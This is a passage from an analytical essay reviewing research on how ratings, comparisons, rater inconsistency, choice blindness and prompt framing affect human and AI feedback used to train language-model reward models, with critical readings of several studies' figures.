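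GPT-3.5's ties in the comparisons mean something different, because its prompt only allowed it to pick one answer or the other. Bansal and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders and recorded a tie when its choice changed with the order, which happened for 47 percent of the pairs.

The real preference reversals are the pairs for which the two methods picked opposite winners. They make up 14.2 percent of all the human pairs, or about 34 percent of the pairs for which both methods produced a winner. For GPT-3.5, the figures are 8.9 percent and about 38 percent. If the two methods were unrelated, the second figure would be about 50 percent.

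### How much could noise explain?

Raters disagree with one another even when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues measured this for comparisons by checking one rater's verdict against the majority of the other three. With full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7 percent. Scoring the human results in the table the same way gives 63 percent agreement between ratings and comparisons. By this measure, changing the method altered the verdict about as much as changing the rater.

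The two figures are not quite comparable. Each method's result combines three people's judgments, which reduces individual noise, so two panels using the same method should agree more often than one person agrees with a panel. How much more is unknown, because four raters per pair are too few to form two panels of three. Some of the disagreement could therefore be due to the method.

Random error alone could produce the 34 percent reversal rate in the human data if each method gave the wrong winner 22 percent of the time. This assumes that raters have one true preference for each pair and that the two methods err independently, in which case they would give opposite winners with probability 2 × 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.34.

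An error rate of that size is plausible. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which ten ChatGPT users compared answers to their own past questions, then repeated the same comparisons by the same method three days later. They preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. Strong preferences were repeated more often (74 percent) than slight ones (59 percent). The sample was small, and the cases that changed include some moves to "about the same" as well as reversals.

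In the data from Bansal and colleagues, too, the less stable preferences were weaker. People's ratings of the two answers differed by an average of 1.58 points where ratings and comparisons agreed on a winner, and 1.28 points where they disagreed. Either noise or a real change in how raters weigh the answers' qualities would produce this pattern, because both reverse close pairs more easily than clear ones.

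Some of the noise is specific to ratings, because people use scales differently, and one person's 5 may be another's 6. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts on Chinese painting both rate and compare the same works. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings scored 0.80 when based on comparisons and 0.70 when based on ratings.

GPT-3.5's reversals are harder to attribute to chance because Bansal and colleagues ran it at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output and excluded comparisons whose results changed with the order of the answers. Its mistakes could still be arbitrary from one answer to the next, even if it would repeat each one when run again.

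### The scale or the second answer

In their main experiment, Bansal and colleagues changed both the kind of response raters gave and whether they could see the other answer. For an appendix, they kept the scale the same, comparing scores from 1 to 7 for two answers shown together with scores for the same answers shown alone. The results still disagreed for 58 percent of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues do not separate ties from reversals in the appendix, or report how often a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first.

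The data from Wang and colleagues cover the opposite case, in which raters see both answers throughout but respond in two ways, by scoring each answer and by choosing between them. The difference between two answers' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the raters' preference. This is much closer agreement than in the Mechanical Turk study, as one would expect if seeing the second answer matters more than the kind of response. But the raters gave their scores and their choice in one sitting, which encourages consistency, and Wang and colleagues averaged only the three most similar judgements of each pair.

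People's scores for an answer do shift depending on what is shown beside it. *SAM Audio* (2025), which describes an audio model, reports that people gave an output lower absolute scores when a better one was beside it. A lower score for the worse output widens the gap between the two without reversing their order, so this shows sensitivity to context but not a preference reversal.

### Do the reversals lean one way?

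Noise has no preferred direction, whereas the evaluability hypothesis predicts that comparison favours the answer whose strength is hard to judge alone.

Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people rate denser answers higher but prefer accurate ones when comparing. The example they discuss in the main text shows the opposite pattern. The instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, following a long list of rules. One answer was a short, plain question, and the other, a little story about peeling an orange, broke more of the rules. Two of the three people who compared them chose the story, one of them because the plain question was "kind of boring in comparison". The people who saw one answer at a time gave the story a 2 and the plain question a 4, and mostly complained about broken rules.

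The appendix contains two more reversals with the raters' explanations. In one, the question was what the video game series Age of Empires is. One answer summarised the text supplied with the question, and the other copied it almost word for word until it ran out of space. All three people who compared them chose the copy for its detail, but when the answers were rated one at a time, the copy scored 4 and the summary 5. In the other reversal, two of three people chose the answer they thought followed the instructions more closely, which is nearer to what the abstract claims. But both answers are single short questions, and nobody mentions density.

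The averages also show no effect of density. The chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words and contained almost the same number of distinct words. Higher-rated answers were not consistently longer either.

Three examples are too few to establish a tendency, but the first two are consistent with evaluability, or how easily a rater can judge a quality without a comparison. Anyone can check a single answer against a list of rules, but it is easier to tell that an answer is dull or thin when a livelier or fuller one is next to it. Raters would then give more weight to rules when rating answers one at a time and more weight to richness when comparing them, which is the opposite of the claim in the abstract.

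Studies of professionals give better evidence of what comparison reveals. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same translators mark errors in translations shown one at a time and two side by side. When two English versions of a Chinese text shared an error, the translators marked the same words in both 27 percent of the time if they saw them separately and 68 percent if they saw them together. They also found more accuracy errors side by side in this language pair. That fits the hypothesis well, because a fluent mistranslation is easy to miss until the translator sees a different version. The overall ranking of the translation systems stayed stable, so the extra errors did not cause a reversal.

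In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge legal documents that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to three intended levels of quality. The higher levels called for deeper analysis, more precision and more nuance. When the lawyers compared two documents, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9 percent of the time. When they scored each document against a detailed checklist, that document scored higher only 54.2 percent of the time, counting a tie as half. Scoring with the checklist also took more than twice as long.

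Lawyers may need a comparison to judge depth and nuance, but the better documents were also usually longer. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the weaker document in some pairs to reverse the difference in length, and asked lawyers to judge again. They estimate that about 66 percent of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. They point out that a longer legal document may be better, so this figure is an upper limit on the bias. The first method is also not a clean test of judging documents one at a time, because lawyers used a checklist instead of giving an overall rating, and each scored three versions of the same document in a row.

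### Each system looks best under its own method

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. They then measured how often the selected answers beat those of an older OpenAI model.

When people judged by comparison, Alpaca-7B won 33.9 percent of the time without any selection, 39.2 percent with selection by the ratings model, and 45.1 percent with selection by the comparisons model. When people judged by rating, the ratings model brought the larger gain, 5.0 points against 4.3 for the comparisons model.

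The second difference is too small to carry much weight by itself. With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model, the crossover was clearer:

| Training data | Wins when judged by ratings | Wins when judged by comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Comparisons | 42.0% | 47.3% |

*Share of wins against the older OpenAI model, from Bansal and colleagues.*

The crossover may have occurred because the two reward models used different formulas, since one predicted scores and the other predicted winners. Bansal and colleagues checked this by converting the ratings into comparisons before training, so that both models used the same formula. The crossover remained, with the ratings model ahead by 4 points when evaluated with ratings and behind by 2.3 when evaluated with comparisons.

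This is the paper's best evidence that the two methods differ systematically. If they differed only in random noise, the system trained on the less noisy data would win under either test. However, GPT-3.5 supplied all the training feedback and also judged the answers in the clearest results, so the crossover may be partly specific to that model. The experiment also doesn't show which qualities each method favours. A developer who tests only by comparison would conclude that comparisons make better training data, while one who tests only by rating could conclude the opposite.

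### AI judges and irrelevant style

Tripathi and colleagues found that irrelevant style flipped AI judges' verdicts about four times as often when the judges compared two answers side by side as when they scored each one separately. The researchers conclude that separate scoring is more robust.

A judge that gives almost every answer the same score would produce the same contrast. When two answers followed the formatting instructions equally well, these judges usually scored them the same. Those ties were correct, because the judges had been asked to assess only formatting. But a judge that barely distinguishes between answers would also tie such pairs, and style would hardly affect its scores.

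Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues helps show whether scores are robust or the scale is just too coarse to register differences. One answer followed all three formatting instructions in the prompt, and the other broke one, two or three of them. The two largest judges could usually identify the compliant answer by either method. When the researchers made the other answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. A scale that was merely coarse would have missed the broken instructions too, so scoring seems to be more robust for rules that a judge can check one at a time.

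It does worse on ordinary answers. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on two sets of answer pairs for which people had already picked the better answer. One set contains ordinary chatbot answers, and the other contains 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't do what the prompt asked.

| AI judge | Ordinary, scored | Ordinary, compared | Adversarial, scored | Adversarial, compared |
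|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

*How often each judge agreed with the human verdict, from Jeong and colleagues.*

Every judge was more accurate when comparing answers than when scoring them one at a time on the ordinary pairs, and less accurate on the adversarial ones. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when it compared adversarial answers, so their superficial features misled it. Some of the gap on ordinary pairs arose because the scores were coarse and could tie. In a third collection, which had no ties, Jeong and colleagues used finer scores, averaging the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Comparison was still more accurate, at 88 percent versus 76 percent for GPT-3.5 and 94 percent versus 90 percent for GPT-4o.

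On the adversarial pairs, the disadvantage of comparing answers side by side shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 points for GPT-4o, and AI judges have improved a great deal since. Yang and colleagues had eight AI judges, including the much newer GPT-5.4, assess the legal documents, and all eight did better when comparing documents than when using the checklist. But those documents were not designed to deceive, so the result provides little evidence about whether newer judges can avoid being misled by superficial features.

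AI judges are inconsistent both when they compare answers side by side and when they score them one at a time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each and also scored every answer 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority verdict, and for 28 percent of the pairs, more than 20 percent did. About 45 percent of the variation in scores came from random differences between repeats rather than differences between answers.

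The paper argues that choosing between two answers creates winners where the scores show no real difference. But both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to differ. Individual pairs could also have had clear winners that cancelled out across the 29, leaving no significant difference overall. The style flips that Tripathi and colleagues found are too frequent to be noise of this kind. They read the judges' probabilities directly, which avoids most of the randomness that comes from asking them repeatedly.

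### Why would comparison amplify style?

In the dictionary study, comparison increased the influence of the attribute that was hard to judge alone. A confident tone seems more like the torn cover, which is easy to judge without a second dictionary. If so, the hypothesis predicts that comparison will reduce the influence of tone, but for these AI judges, tone had more influence in comparisons.

One explanation is that comparing answers makes a judge more sensitive to every kind of difference. The judge notices differences in quality more, but when two answers match in quality and differ only in tone, tone is the only difference left to notice. This would explain why comparison does well on ordinary answers and poorly on matched ones. The explanation fits the adversarial pairs less well. If every quality gained weight in the same proportion, comparison would break ties but would rarely turn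 a right verdict into a wrong one. GPT-3.5's fall from 52 to 36 percent suggests that surface qualities gained weight relative to following the instructions.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that a judge comparing two answers takes a shortcut, and they cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complicated choices by attending to only a few features. They examined 100 wrong comparisons that came with an explanation, and in 64 of them the explanation correctly identified what was wrong with the answer the judge chose. In another test, the prompt asked for one example of artificial intelligence, and GPT-3.5 preferred a list of many applications to a description of a single robot vacuum cleaner, praising the list's breadth. When it evaluated the list by itself, as part of a combined method that Jeong and colleagues propose, it pointed out that the prompt had asked for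 only one example. These judges could find the flaws but gave them too little weight when comparing answers.

The evaluability hypothesis can also explain the result, because an attribute can be easy to see but hard to evaluate. Students could read that a dictionary had 10,000 entries but did not know whether that was a lot. Similarly, a judge can see that an answer is confident without knowing how confident a good answer should be, and a lawyer may not know whether a memo is short until they see a longer one. But a judge can check whether an answer follows formatting instructions without comparing it to another. On this reading, style was harder to evaluate than obedience to instructions in the experiments on AI judges, which would explain why comparison favoured style.

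This argument could explain any result after the fact. Hsee avoided that problem by asking students how well they understood grades and program counts, then using their answers to predict which programmer would gain from a comparison. None of these studies of AI answers did this, with either human or AI judges.

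## Do wording and repetition change what raters say?

Bansal and colleagues did not report how often raters contradict themselves when the method stays the same. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for people who had scored the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They argue that many of the scores don't reflect a preference, and that developers should check whether scores do before deciding how to combine different raters' views.

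*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes about 8,000 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models together, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which the raters did not see. They had no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

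In *PluriHarms*, the source of the other dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They judged requests a user might send to a chatbot, not the chatbot's answers. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the low end of the scale, and one about how to traffic children across borders marked the high end.

Neither dataset came from a repeat test, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They used a small language model to measure how close two prompts were in meaning, on a scale where identical prompts score 1. They accepted pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody saw the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9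 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

### What the counts include

Both rates include many differences that are not contradictions. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65. In 70 others, the person gave different scores to different answers, which could reflect a real preference. The paper does not report how many of the consistent pairs had identical answers, so the true rate of contradiction on repeats is unknown.

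The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs equivalent and one prompt more harmful than the other in the remaining four, so the scores for those four should differ. In their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from people who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which they class there as consistent.

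The threshold is also low. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If such shifts follow a bell curve around zero, about a third will exceed one standard deviation however careful the raters are.

One PRISM rater wrote "Hello" three times, received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that no plausible preference could produce those scores. But PRISM raters usually saw several answers at once, so the same greeting could seem curt next to a warmer one and good next to a reply that made no sense. Kirk and colleagues hid the slider's numbers partly so that people would not tie their scores in one conversation to those in another, and they acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's scores. PRISM includes the other answers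 each rater saw, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report checking them.

### Four kinds of response and four tests

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real view. The idea comes from Converse's 1964 research on public opinion, in which many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. A person assembles a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The paper puts Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals and Tversky and Kahneman's framing effects in this category. A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, such as a misread answer. A genuine preference is stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and predicts what the person will choose, although it may be loosely formed.

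They propose four tests of consistency:

- **Temporal:** does the rater give the same item a similar score later?
- **Framing:** do two wordings with the same meaning get similar scores?
- **Order:** does the preference survive a change in the order of presentation?
- **Cross-item:** does the rater take a coherent position across different items that involve the same value?

On a 100-point scale, a rater's temporal score would be the share of repeated items whose two scores fall within, say, 15 points of each other. The framing score works the same way for reworded items. A rater can pass all four tests and still measure the wrong thing. For example, one rater could always take "helpful" to mean informative and another could always take it to mean comforting, and both would be perfectly consistent.

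Ghafouri and colleagues used the PRISM data to test consistency over time. They classified by hand the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example and scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine greeting: 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the way of asking |
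| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection: 63, 85 | Use for training |

*Classification of the 44 PRISM cases, from Ghafouri and colleagues.*

The neutral reply about Kanye West shows how a constructed preference could work. A rater thinking about balance might score it highly but mark it down as evasive on another day.

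Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They treat this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but it largely reflects their own judgement, because they assigned the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content. They also classified only inconsistent cases, so the 57 percent that were non-attitudes does not show how common non-attitudes are among all scores.

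### Two wordings of one request

The evidence on wording comes from the three PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. A person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases.

| Pair of prompts | Average scores | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives; where its CEO studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
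| Finding flaws in an app, as a security researcher; as a student of security testing | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems, in two technical phrasings | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

*From Ghafouri and colleagues.*

The Goldman Sachs prompts are requests for different facts, and most people thought both were harmless, which limited how large the gap could be. Without that pair, the share of large gaps rises to 23 percent.

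Many people's scores for the app prompts changed a lot, but the two averages were almost equal. The changes had no consistent direction, so a model trained on the scores would receive mostly noise. The reactor results look more like a framing effect, because the average dropped by 15 points from one phrasing to the other. One person scored the two phrasings 100 and 0. A model trained on these scores could learn to treat one phrasing as safer.

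Still, raters may have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts, since maximising power output may sound more like ordinary engineering than ignoring alarms to raise reactivity rapidly. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that independent checks would strengthen the result. A larger gap is that no PluriHarms rater scored an identical prompt twice, so nobody can tell how much of the 16.7 percent is due to the wording and how much would have appeared anyway.

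Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people and included two pairs of reworded prompts. The average score shifted by 17.7 points across the pairs, and the shift was statistically significant for one of them (p = 0.025). Two participants (about 13 percent) changed a score by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, because an average shift that large should involve more than two people. The survey is also too small to support firm conclusions.

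### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, and the more consistent half scored harm 13.19 points higher on average. Across individuals, inconsistency and average score had a correlation of −0.65. The researchers stress this pattern because contradictions tend to average out when they have no direction.

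This measure of consistency uses neither repeated nor reworded prompts. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated:

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance in random sets of the same rater's scores)

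A value near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within the theme as across prompts picked at random.

However, prompts on one theme do not all deserve the same score. Li and colleagues generated eleven versions of each starting prompt, from benign to unmistakably harmful, and chose the final 150 to cover the whole range. A rater who marks everything on a subject as very harmful will therefore look more consistent than one who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe requests, and will also have a higher average score. The correlation could thus reflect how strict raters are rather than how stable their judgments are.

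Raters who score everything near the top of the scale might also seem consistent just because their scores vary little. The formula corrects for this when someone rates every prompt between 90 and 100, because the variance is low both within a theme and in random sets, and the division cancels it out. It doesn't fully correct for it when the upper limit of the scale compresses the scores in a harmful theme more than the rest.

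Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts in one theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five milder prompts outside it 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The variance is 250 within the theme and averages 917 in random sets, so the rater's inconsistency, the ratio of the two, is 0.27. A strict rater sees the same differences but scores every prompt 30 points higher, up to the limit of 100. The theme's scores become 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, the variances fall to 80 and 684, and the inconsistency falls to 0.12, although neither rater has made an error. The bottom of the scale could have the opposite effect in mild themes, so the net bias in the real data is unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues report no check for this bias.

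Their abstract also says that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average scores by over 13 points. But 13.19 points is the difference between the two halves' average scores, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. That figure comes from simulated panels of five raters, with 50 as the dividing line between harmful and harmless. Panels from the consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore flipped 11.3 percent of verdicts. The published figure seems to add the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent.

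Li and colleagues also deliberately chose borderline prompts, aiming to draw 64 percent of the set from the middle three of their eleven harm levels. With so many prompts near the dividing line, any group somewhat stricter than average would flip many verdicts. The simulation does not show that the stricter verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

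### Inattention or ordinary noise

A simpler explanation for much of this inconsistency is that raters get bored. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that raters who pass attention checks are also inconsistent, though they give no separate figures for these raters. They add that inconsistency varies with the content and wording of the prompt. Boredom could also explain the link with content, because people are likely to stop paying attention when rating a greeting.

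On average, however, the PluriHarms raters' scores varied less within a theme than across random sets of prompts, so they were not answering at random. The raters also did not divide into a careful group and a careless one. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent they were, so developers could not solve the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

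Others might accept that the scores are noisy but say that developers already know how to handle noise, for example with a statistical model that gives each rater an error rate and each item a difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue, reasonably, that the four kinds of response need different treatment. If raters have no view, there is nothing to recover from their answers, but if they are constructing a view on the spot, a clearer question might help. They also argue that ordinary noise models cope badly with errors that lean towards leniency, but this argument depends on the doubtful finding about direction.

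Ordinary noise could still account for a lot, as it did when ChatGPT users repeated their own comparisons after three days.

### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

People may also have little insight into why they prefer an answer. In experiments on choice blindness, a researcher asks someone to choose between two things, secretly swaps them, and asks the person to explain the choice. In the original study, which used photographs of faces, participants failed to notice 87 percent of the swaps when they happened.

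In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online, who each read 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's public comparison data and chose the better answer in each pair. On the page after four of the 20 choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

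One participant had chosen an answer that discussed the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that answer's "specific and accurate information".

Wu made the swap after the participant had chosen, and the page showed only one answer. The experiment shows that people can fail to recognise a choice they made moments earlier, and can give reasons that had nothing to do with it. That is a problem for developers who use raters' written explanations to work out what raters value. The experiment provides much less evidence about the choices themselves. A normal training pipeline would have stored the original choice, so the result does not show that the stored label would have been wrong.

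The explanations also suggest that people remembered more than they reported. Wu had language models classify the explanations, then checked the results by hand. In 34.5 percent of the swapped trials, the explanation matched the answer the person had chosen, compared with 21 percent that matched the substitute. Most of the rest were too vague to trace to either. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap afterwards. Wu argues that noticing the swap without objecting makes no difference, because the rater produces the same corrupted training signal either way. That would be true if a pipeline recorded the swapped answer as the rater's choice, but here the swap affected only the explanation page.

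For some of the pairs, participants may have had little reason to prefer either answer, and so little to remember. Their choices agreed with the labels already in Anthropic's data only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give about 50 percent. Wu also trains reward models on deliberately swapped labels, but that tests how models respond to wrong labels, not how often raters produce them.

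A swap could affect later labels. Wu cites earlier research in which people who had accepted a swapped face favoured it in later choices. The new experiment did not test whether this happens with AI answers.

### Feedback collection as a survey

Survey researchers have dealt with unstable answers for decades. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that developers who collect human feedback are running a survey, because they select people, ask them questions and combine the answers. The developers are also moderating content, they argue, because the results determine what a chatbot may say. D'Alonzo and colleagues examine OpenAI's public reports and product documents since 2017, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters.

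D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of survey standards in several ways. Survey designers should show that their questions measure what they are meant to measure, which here requires a clear and shared meaning for "helpful". They should also define the population their respondents represent and justify how they combine and interpret the answers. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge whether a system reflects a range of views.

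Booth makes a blunter case in *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), an essay for CNTR, a research centre at Brown University. She writes that companies often screen raters for agreeable preferences, then tell them what their preferences should mean. By the time a model learns from the results, the original preferences may be unrecognisable.

The comparison with surveys is limited because pollsters want people's own opinions and treat it as a fault when a change in wording alters the answers, while developers often write guidelines for raters in order to change their answers. PRISM had no guidelines, and PluriHarms asked people to use their own values, so contradictions in those datasets may not be typical of professionals who follow detailed rules.

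Survey methods would still help separate noise from wording effects. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving raters some items twice, at least 20 items apart, and asking about others in two equivalent wordings. They estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a $5,000 rating project would add about $250 to the cost. If scores differed more between two wordings than when the same wording was repeated, the extra difference would be evidence of a framing effect.

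## Do trained reward models show framing effects?

A reward model always gives the same score to the same prompt and answer, so testers don't have to repeat questions to separate the effect of wording from noise, as they do with human raters. If its ranking of two answers changes when only the wording of the prompt changes, the wording caused the change. Because the model receives the prompt, it could learn to prefer one answer under one wording and the other answer under another.

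In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for framing effects in ten publicly available reward models. Nine came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the leading model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every possible one-token answer. Tokens are the units of text that language models read and write, such as words, parts of words, emoji and bits of computer code. The models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

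The researchers then compared the scores with two dictionaries of emotional tone, one of which rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Positive words scored higher, as they should for this question. But the scores rose more steeply with tone among positive words than among negative ones. A model with this pattern might put "wonderful" well above "good" but give "bad" and "horrible" similar scores.

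Eight of the ten models showed the pattern for "greatest", and nine did for "best thing ever". For "worst thing ever", negative words scored higher, and on average the models separated them more finely than positive words, but only five of the ten models showed this reversed pattern.

### Choosing one holiday and cancelling another

Christian and colleagues see a parallel with how people choose and reject. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Eldar Shafir, one holiday had several strong attractions and several serious drawbacks, and the other was average in every way. Shafir asked some participants which holiday they preferred, and others which they would cancel if they had booked both. He suggests that people look for strengths when they choose and weaknesses when they reject, so an option with plenty of both is disproportionately likely to be chosen and also to be rejected.

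The reward models seem to do something similar, becoming more sensitive to positive words when the question is positive and to negative words when it is negative. But the human evidence is weaker than Christian and colleagues suggest. They write that people asked which holiday to cancel pick the one with more negative features. In Shafir's original study, as reported in *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021), 67 percent of participants preferred that holiday when choosing, but fewer than half, 48 percent, cancelled it. There is still a real asymmetry, because the two figures add up to 115 and would add up to 100 if cancelling were the mirror image of choosing.

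Chandrashekar and colleagues then repeated Shafir's eight problems with 1,026 people. In the holiday problem, 44 percent preferred the extreme option and 51 percent cancelled it, a total of 96 percent, so the effect disappeared. Of the eight problems, two showed an effect like the original, two showed the opposite and four showed none.

In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) reply that the old materials no longer work because people's attitudes have changed. In another of the problems, participants award or deny a parent custody of a child, and the parent people once saw as neutral now seems quite appealing to them. Shafir and Cheek had people rate a list of traits and used the ratings to build two new versions of the problem. In the first, 71 percent awarded custody to the parent with strong good and bad traits and 57 percent denied it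 to the same parent, a total of 128. The second version gave a total of 119. The effect therefore seems real but sensitive to the exact options.

### Raters who only say which answer is better

Christian and colleagues also suggest how feedback could produce the asymmetry. Developers ask raters which answer is better, not which is worse. If "better" draws attention to strengths, the feedback will contain less information about differences between bad answers. The reward model may then distinguish poorly between slightly harmful and very harmful answers, which would matter a great deal when training is meant to avoid harm.

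One result fits this idea. The researchers compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users made 1.8 million comparisons between things, people and concepts. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the models' agreement with people was 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. For example, people ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. However, users were asked "Which do you rank higher?", so the data cannot show how they would have ranked the same items if asked which was worse.

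### Is the asymmetry a framing effect?

Tversky and Kahneman's disease programmes had the same outcomes under both descriptions, so a change in preference was a contradiction. Asking for the best thing and asking for the worst thing are different questions, so it is sensible for a reward model to favour "love" for the first and "murder" for the second. Only the asymmetry in how finely the model separates positive and negative words resembles a framing effect.

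Even the asymmetry has a simpler explanation. If the question asks for the best thing ever, "tedious" and "horrible" are both wrong answers, and it hardly matters which is more negative, but positive words can be better or worse answers. For "worst", the reverse is true. A model that distinguishes more finely among good answers than among bad ones would therefore produce both results without any framing effect. The distribution of scores supports this explanation, because for every question most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher.

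This also limits what the raters' instructions could explain. If asking for the "better" answer had made the models more sensitive to positive words in general, they should have stayed more sensitive to them when the question asked for the worst thing. At most, the instruction could have made them more sensitive to differences among good answers, whatever the tone. To test this, researchers would have to train two reward models from the same starting point, one on answers to "which is better?" and one on answers to "which is worse?". Christian and colleagues analysed reward models that were already trained, and say that poor documentation of the training data makes it hard to trace a model's behaviour to its cause. They also acknowledge, when discussing answers longer than one word, that they did not formally test hypotheses about framing effects.

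Some answers scored well on both questions, which looks more like Shafir's extreme holiday. They include "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. "Depends" is a fair reply to either question, so its high scores don't contradict each other, but "sonder" is harder to defend as both the best and the worst thing ever. Other answers scored badly on both, including fragments of computer code and some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that the words for minority groups scored badly because they appear often in the rejected answers in safety training data.

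Training compares only answers to the same prompt, so the scores for different prompts are not comparable. In a search for high-scoring short phrases with one of the models, the best answers to "worst thing ever" scored about 3 to 5, while the best answers to "best thing ever" scored about 8. This gap need not reflect a penalty for negative questions.

### What comes from the starting model

A reward model starts out as a language model, so a human-like bias in its scores could come from the text it first learned from rather than from raters. One candidate is a preference for familiar words, which would resemble the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often. After allowing for emotional tone, Christian and colleagues found that more common words scored higher in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect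 the reward models inherited this from the language models, which learn how common each word is.

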